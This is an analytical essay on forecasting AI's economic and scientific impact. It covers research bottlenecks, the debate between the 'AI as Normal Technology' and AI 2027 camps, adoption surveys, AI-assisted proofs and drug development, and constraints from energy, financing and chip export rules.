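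The missing rate matters because whatever remains slow comes to dominate the total. Suppose that choosing problems and judging results take a fifth of researchers' time, and that AI speeds up only the rest. If it makes the rest s times as fast, researchers as a whole become

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

times as productive. At s = 10 the result is 3.6, and at s = 100 it is 4.8. It can never exceed 5, however good the agents become at running experiments. If AI also made choosing and judging twice as fast, the limit would rise to 10.

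Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat their forecasts as upper bounds if the ability to pick problems improves more slowly than the ability to design experiments. Weakness at picking problems may not slow research soon, because a company with plenty of good ideas can gain a lot by testing them faster. How long it can keep gaining this way depends on how many untested ideas its researchers already have, which none of these studies measured.

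## How fast AI is put to use

Researchers at the leading AI companies can start using a new model as soon as it exists. Hospitals, law firms and factories take longer, and some people expect them to take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy profoundly but gradually, because an invention has its effects only when people use it.

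### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay.

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
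|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of how much users gain | Reliability lags behind capability |
| Early adoption | People build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

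Time horizons and capability indexes measure only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take time.

One reason is that products often fail outside the laboratory. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is too late for an early warning. Such failures make people cautious about using AI where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as commit a crime, so that decisions can be made about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical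 techniques.

Newer systems have a similar problem. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gets the same result each time, still works when its surroundings change slightly, detects its own failures, and avoids failures that are hard to undo.

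An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company could give it those and leave the rest to people. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. A process of five such tasks would then succeed only 17 percent of the time. If reliability kept rising by five to ten percentage points every two years, a company that needed another 20 points would wait four to eight years.

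Some products can also improve only through use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads and could expand the tests only cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest with an AI company.

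Finally, organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest includes working out what customers need, testing the program and taking responsibility for it. If agents did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. For larger gains, companies would have to reorganise the other two thirds. Narayanan thinks this takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

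### What would count against the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" is imprecise, and they decline to make it much more precise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but they won't describe 2035 or 2045. They also write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument. The argument concerns what happens after a model is built, so a longer time horizon is not evidence against it.

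Rapid changes in how AI is used would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They accept that it will have been proved wrong if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best people. They think they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, and if they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about most of their view.

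The original essay also makes two predictions about ability that are easier to check: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By July 2026, AI systems had matched skilled forecasters on short-range questions. That does not refute the first prediction, but the systems would not have to improve much more to refute it.

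### Faster routes into use

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan only has to type a question, while a hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

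Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures often count minor uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys give very different impressions of how much AI has changed the profession, so a forecaster has to decide which kind of use to predict.

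The guide reports that almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which selects a suitable model automatically. The low initial use supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because people ignored a better tool they already had, but the later rise supports their critics, because a change in the product quickly removed the obstacle.

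Capable agents may do much of the work of adopting AI themselves. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, points out that earlier technologies forced people to restructure jobs around them, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job. It adds that bold companies could outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. The AI Futures Project also doubts that machines must learn slowly from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades spent on self-driving cars may only show how inefficiently today's AI learns.

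These arguments are about future systems, and the slow gains in reliability suggest that current agents can't yet do this for most organisations. The critics have better evidence for a narrower claim, that AI can speed up AI research without spreading through the economy. AI companies are experts in their own products and face little regulation. At OpenAI, for example, agents overtook people in hours worked within a few months. If adoption inside AI companies is enough to produce far more capable AI, slow adoption by hospitals would not delay it.

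Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI would still face the same obstacles outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could help overcome many of them, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Neither side can settle this with data on today's models.

### A joint statement and later revisions

The two groups disagree less about the next few years than the titles of their work suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. They later published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

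It relies on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that industries would gradually hand tasks over to AI as they came to trust it. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

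Both thought that AI might match or beat human experts on all the leading benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028. Yet neither would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. An AI can have a high average score and still occasionally make mistakes that no travel agent would, such as booking a ticket to the wrong city. Both expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

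Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with *AI 2027* about what would follow. Three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

A year later, the *AI 2027* group had moved away from the joint statement's forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It thought there was about an even chance that a top-expert-dominating AI, a milestone close to strong AGI, would exist before 2028. The group had clarified in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. These dates are therefore not direct predictions of what will happen.

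Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on self-improving AI. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. By July 2026 Narayanan thought it achievable in the laboratory, and said that the normal-technology framework holds unless something like it makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He expects such a system to improve mainly in speed and efficiency, which a program can check, and not in creativity. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reports early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan still expects reorganising work to take a couple of decades.

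### Electric motors and hybrid corn

The main historical evidence for slow adoption comes from the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David, who found that productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove machines throughout the building through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and left everything else in place, which gained them little. The large gains came once they realised that electricity could power machines anywhere on the factory floor, so they could arrange them in the order of production. That meant redesigning buildings, training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. Owners had to work out the details by trial and error.

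The case shows that a better source of power was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that AI will also take 40 years. The 40 years are counted from the first power station, so they include the time it took to supply factories with electricity, whereas AI companies can reach most customers over the existing internet. Only the time factories spent reorganising is a close parallel, and the 40-year figure does not separate it from the time spent on supply.

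Hybrid seed corn is a useful comparison because farmers could plant it in their existing fields with little reorganisation. According to Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, the first company to sell hybrid corn was founded in 1926, and by 1945 the crop covered 90 percent of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the United States. Europe followed in the 1950s and the rest of the world in the 1960s. Even so, it took about two decades to spread through one region, and roughly as long again to reach much of the world. Its spread was regular, however. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers and found that adoption followed an S-curve.

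More recent technologies have generally spread faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. In the United States, 40 percent of adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

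### Access, regular use and changed production

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures because they count different things. The table combines results from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The last row comes from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

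| What is counted in the United States | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| People who use it for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Firms whose workers use AI for their tasks | 23% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| Firms that use AI in at least one business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
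| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Access to AI no longer limits its use much. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These totals include both people who ask one question a week and people who work with AI all day.

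The share of work hours spent using AI, 0.5 to 3.5 percent, amounts to only 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The same study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive. These estimates predate agents that can work alone for hours. Measures of the time people spend using AI will increasingly miss the work that agents do unattended.

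Within firms, use is still narrow. Bonney and colleagues found in a Census Bureau survey that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used it mainly for writing, analysing documents and finding information. Two thirds of firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs. AI use was much more common among large firms, reaching 50 to 60 percent of very large ones in information, professional services and finance.

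The study also supports part of the AI Futures Project's argument, that individuals can get ahead of their institutions. Workers sometimes used AI in firms that had not adopted it, though workers in firms that had adopted it did not always use it.

Changes in production are harder to find. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These effects come from spending on AI and from investors' wealth, so they would appear even if using AI had not yet made anyone more productive. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

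### Extrapolating adoption

ChatGPT's user numbers have followed a fairly regular trend since its rapid start. According to the guide, it took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, so extrapolating from the first two months would have greatly overestimated its growth. From early 2024, a forecast of one doubling a year would have given about 640 million users in October 2025 and just under 1.3 billion in September 2026. OpenAI reported over 800 million and 1.2 billion for those months. The match is only approximate, since the later figures count weekly users and the earlier ones may not. The trend also has to end soon, because three more doublings would exceed the world's population.

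Data on business use are less consistent because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking whether they used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 by the old definition, and 18 percent did at the end of the year by the new one.

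The break is even larger when firms are weighted by number of employees. Just before the new results came out, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated the weighted share at 11 percent, after a recent fall of one percentage point. Bonney and colleagues put it at 32 percent for November to January. Use cannot have nearly tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the change in the question. That change also makes it hard to tell whether the earlier fall was the start of a decline or a brief fluctuation.

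Adoption is quite predictable over short periods, though, because firms know their own plans. The survey asks them whether they expect to use AI within six months, and TechInformed describes a study by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US statistical agency, that compared their answers with what happened. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were. Firms' predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by only 14 percent. At that pace, the share would have reached the expected level at least four months late.

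Longer forecasts of AI use depend on the shape of the curve, as do longer forecasts of time horizons. The table shows when the share of firms using AI would reach 50 percent under four assumptions, if it was 18 percent in mid-December 2025 and 21 percent in mid-May 2026. The first assumption uses the growth rate that Allen reports for the year to September 2025, which is based on the old survey question.

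| Assumption after May 2026 | Half of American firms use AI |
|---|---|
| Growth of 68% a year | early 2028 |
| Growth at the rate since December 2025, about 45% a year | autumn 2028 |
| An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | spring 2029 |
| The same number of percentage points each month | mid-2030 |

The dates span about two and a half years, slightly more than the two-year gap between when AI would reach a working-year time horizon at METR's faster and slower rates. The recent growth rate is also uncertain. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share moved between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, a range as wide as the increase in the example. The share will never reach half if the ceiling is below 50 percent, which could be the case if many small firms have little use for AI.

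Adoption is therefore easier to forecast than a benchmark score over six months, but not clearly easier over several years. The forecast also depends on whether it covers the number of users or how much they use AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, which means it doubled about every 3.6 months. The number of American firms using AI took about 16 months to double, even at the faster rate in the table. Much of the revenue growth probably came from customers using AI more heavily. The update forecast that revenue growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, but this was an intuitive judgement.

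Changes in how people work and live are even harder to predict, and sometimes even their direction is unclear. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Forecasters have no measured trend to extend for the reorganisation of work. If Narayanan is right that this reorganisation has barely begun, they have to estimate its pace from precedents such as the electrification of factories, and the time those precedents took varies by decades.

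## Does faster AI mean faster progress in other technologies?

Before anyone can adopt a new drug or material, someone has to invent it and show that it works. AI might shorten that stage far more than it shortens adoption. In the boldest forecasts, AI compresses a century of progress into a decade.

### A century in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. The term means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026.

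Amodei starts from the claim that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some discoveries also could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. CRISPR is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its promise is easy to see now that someone has shown it works.

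Amodei doubts that progress could be 100 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critique of his essay, objects that AI would not stop improving at the level of the best people. Amodei answers in a footnote that factors other than intelligence would increasingly limit what smarter AI could add.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar figure for technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times as efficient to run and the supply of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, the total grows at nearly AI's rate.

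Their model assumes that ideas get harder to find and that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Under these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow 600-fold over the decade, or about one doubling a year. In their conservative case, it grows ten million-fold. That is far above the requirement even after they raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments, so they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. But raising the requirement accounts for slow experiments only if more thinking can make up for them, which it can't do when a treatment needs five years of observation.

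### The slowest step

The main objection is that the slowest step limits the overall pace, as it can within AI research. Suppose a project takes ten years, with six years of design and analysis and four of testing. If AI makes only the design and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if design and analysis took no time, the project would still take four years, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

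Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds that a laboratory can spend what it saves on the steps that remain slow. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the remaining work also receives 1.5 times as much money. If infinitely productive AI takes over some of the human tasks as well, progress speeds up by

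1 / (2ρ/3)²

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. The result is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, 9 if it takes over half and 225 if it takes over 90 percent. These figures assume bottlenecks of the strength that earlier research estimated for the median scientific field, from differences between human teams.

In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In economics, Jones's own field, for example, a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in the field has not sped up nearly as much.

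The same reasoning leads to forecasts of slow change for the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that every kind of task is essential, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back output. In its model, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to such bottlenecks.

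MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. This is a fair defence, but it makes their claim less useful to anyone waiting for a particular technology. Amodei's version is more vulnerable to the objection because it predicts acceleration in medicine itself.

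### Redesigning the slow step or running it in parallel

The limit of 2.5 holds only while testing takes four years. If researchers found a reliable one-year test, the project in the example would take 1.6 years, which is more than six times as fast. Amodei expects AI to help in this way, for instance by developing cell experiments that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people.

Running tests in parallel can bring the first success forward, even though each test takes just as long. Suppose each candidate drug has a 10 percent chance of working and takes four years to test. Testing them one at a time takes 40 years on average to find a drug that works. Testing ten at once gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one within four years, assuming the candidates fail independently. If they are all based on the same mistaken theory of the disease, the other nine tests add little.

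AI can also choose better candidates to test. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get scientific output. Under that formula, doubling the success rate of designs doubles output, even if each test takes as long as before.

Waiting is hardest to avoid when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Amodei says experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years. The table uses one illustrative duration from each range.

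| Type of experiment | One round | Five rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Animals | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| People | 3 years | 15 years |

### Results that a computer can check

A computer can check some mathematical proofs in milliseconds. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025), Duraisamy guessed that reasoning and routine mathematical work make up about 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could speed up the field about tenfold. Duraisamy warned that such shares could change, and AI has since begun to reduce the time needed to check proofs too.

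Mathematicians can take years to evaluate a difficult new proof. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits AI because the checker rejects any false step a model produces, and the model has to try again. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they care about.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and released it as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of proofs, reviewed the code independently and announced on 21 November 2026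 that they were confident the proof was correct.

AI can speed up the checking of proofs as well as their discovery. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and Anthropic later set out to turn the 129-page proof into Lean code that a computer can check, a job it expected to take several years. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that an internal model finished in 11 days with only occasional guidance from people, although about 7 percent of the result came from earlier attempts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, said that the code proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone and is robust enough for others to build on.

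Programs can have machine-checked proofs too, but these used to take a lot of labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software can call on a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired bugs it found, including one in an image decoder that appeared only when the decoder had about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

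The proofs show that the code will not crash under stated conditions, but not that it does what its users want. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated environment. Claude also derived the specifications from existing tests, which made it easier to decide what to prove. For software without such tests, someone would need to work out the specifications first.

Researchers are already applying the method to harder cases. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a framework for using AI agents to verify an operating system kernel that accounts for interrupts, shared memory and power failures.

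### Drugs and the length of trials

AI has had large successes in the early stages of drug development. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, compared this to a billion years of work by doctoral students. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes his comparison but disputes that AI will soon make science much faster. Once researchers know a protein's structure, they still have to find a compound that acts on the protein without serious side effects, then test the compound in cells, animals and people.

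Agrawal and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. AI could shorten the search for a compound that much, but not the whole process if human trials still take years.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell its effect from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to

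1 / (size of the effect)²

Testing a drug with twice the effect takes about a quarter as many patients. Regulators can also move faster on very effective products, as they did when they approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. Amodei expects such drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

COVID-19 was a favourable case, though, because infections were common and appeared quickly. A smaller trial of a cancer drug still has to follow patients long enough to see whether they live longer. Amodei recognises the problem for drugs against ageing, which takes decades, and hopes that researchers will find early signs in the body that reliably predict the outcome. Showing that those signs are reliable would also take time.

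### More papers without more progress

AI can also speed up the writing of papers without speeding up scientific progress. *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. It compares using AI to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

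Researchers' attention is one such bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chu and Evans's finding that when a field publishes more papers, its researchers concentrate on those that are already well cited, and it is harder for new ideas to get noticed. AI may add to the problem by making work more alike. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each extra AI essay, and the gap widened as the pool grew. Admissions essays are only indirect evidence about research, where a writer may have to change course because of experimental results.

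AI also introduces errors into research. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors caused by machine learning, most of them from before generative AI. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that checking AI-generated papers now takes so much human effort that publishing has become slower and more expensive. Mathematicians can use computers to do much of that checking, but a biologist who doubts a result may have to repeat the experiment.

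These studies show that the number of papers can't be used to measure how much AI has accelerated science. They don't show that AI has slowed science overall, and many of the errors came from older tools.

### Which dates an AI trend can help predict

AI trends are most informative when people know roughly how much work a job involves and a computer can check each part. Even then, extrapolating the time horizon may give too late a date. Suppose that translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken one person three working years, or 6,000 hours. November's horizon of a working week would have to double about 7.2 times to reach that length, which would take 26 months at METR's latest rate. But Claude had already finished the job, probably because it could divide the proof into about 30,000 smaller theorems and check each one separately.

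It is much harder to predict when AI will solve an open problem, even if a computer can check the answer quickly. Nobody knows how many hours of human work an open problem needs, so a forecaster can't place it on METR's chart. The 2023 survey's forecast for problems like the Riemann hypothesis was more than 20 years too late. A forecaster could expect from the capability trend that AI would solve harder problems over time, but not that this problem would take six weeks in the autumn of 2026.

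Where experiments take most of the time, further progress in AI has little effect on the completion date. If AI speeds up design 100-fold instead of tenfold, the ten-year project finishes only about six and a half months sooner. The length of the tests matters much more, and it can set an earliest date. If a drug enters a three-year trial in January 2027, its results will not arrive before 2030 unless the trial stops early. Nobody can set such a date if researchers have not yet designed the trial, because AI might help them find a faster test or a drug that works well enough to need only a small one.

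## Money, hardware, law and public opposition

People who do no research also affect how soon a technology arrives. Lenders decide whether a company can build a data centre, governments decide who may buy chips or use a model, and voters can turn down a building project. Their decisions can affect invention, the supply of hardware and power, or the use of the technology. A government that reviews every new model for 30 days delays each release by 30 days without necessarily slowing research. But if a government restricts the growth of compute, progress slows, and the delay is longer for each later milestone.

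Measuring such a delay requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Some cases allow a direct comparison, but in others the estimate has to come from a model or from the company involved.

### Electricity, memory and packaging

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Doubling between 2025 and 2030 means growth of about 15 percent a year, slightly less than the 17 percent in 2025.

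The projection would have been higher without shortages. Earlier in the year, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept the outlook for 2030 close to the one from 2025, despite a surge in AI use and investment, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. The comparison comes from the agency's own modelling, since nobody can observe what would have happened without those bottlenecks.

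Some of the shortages will last for years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are wary of building many new factories for a boom that may not last. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to continue until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one component, is also scarce. Developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by proposing 70 gigawatts of power plants at their own sites, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction.

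Construction has been fast so far. The IEA followed 93 AI data centres whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, doubling about every seven months. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete, which at the same pace would be around August 2027. Further growth would then depend on sites that may still lack a grid connection. This fits with METR's finding that compute was unlikely to hold Anthropic back within 12 months. The shortages are more likely to slow growth in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027.

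It is hard to estimate how much an electricity shortage would delay AI capabilities, because new chips do more calculation with the same energy and companies can move chips from serving customers to training. If compute growth does slow, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that growth in time horizons will slow in the same proportion, though AI labour could soften the effect.

### What the fall in AI shares did to borrowing

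AI companies' shares and bonds have fallen together since October 2026, as investors came to doubt that revenue would arrive soon enough to justify the debt. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports how much bond spreads rose in the three months to early December. A spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above a safe benchmark. The last column of the table shows how much each rise adds to the yearly cost of $10 billion of new debt.

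| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Extra interest a year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 percentage points | $15 million |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | $178 million |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 points | $557 million |

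The four largest companies can easily absorb the increase. Together, the big cloud companies had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by the start of December, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. In September, before the fall, KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* reported a Goldman Sachs forecast of $420 billion for 2027, 60 percent above the bank's estimate for 2026. That puts the 2026 estimate at about $260 billion, which the companies have already passed, unless the two sources count debt differently.

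Smaller builders have changed their plans. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5 percent, and it plans to avoid issuing more through 2027 unless yields fall. It can still borrow at 7 to 7.5 percent by pledging Nvidia chips as security. Firmus, a data-centre operator, withdrew a share listing that would have valued it at $30.5 billion, and SoftBank's SB Energy shelved a $50 billion listing, according to EnterpriseAM's *Investors turn on the debt behind the AI build-out* (2026).

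The effect on compute will appear late, because a data centre that fails to get funding this autumn would not have opened for a year or more. It may also overlap with the effect of power shortages. Edged Compute's bonds were downgraded one notch after power transmission delays pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. Loans of about $18 billion for an Oracle project in New Mexico came under stress after power permit delays. In these cases the power problem caused the financing problem, so a forecaster who subtracted compute for both would count the same lost capacity twice.

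A longer slump would matter more. Barbuscia's *Juicy yields pull junk bond 'tourists' towards high-grade AI debt* cites a Vanguard estimate that the large technology companies could spend almost $800 billion on AI in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, most of it borrowed. If lenders held spending at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add computing power every year, but the amount they add could grow only if chips became better or cheaper.

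### The chip rule and Moonshot's next model

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

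A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

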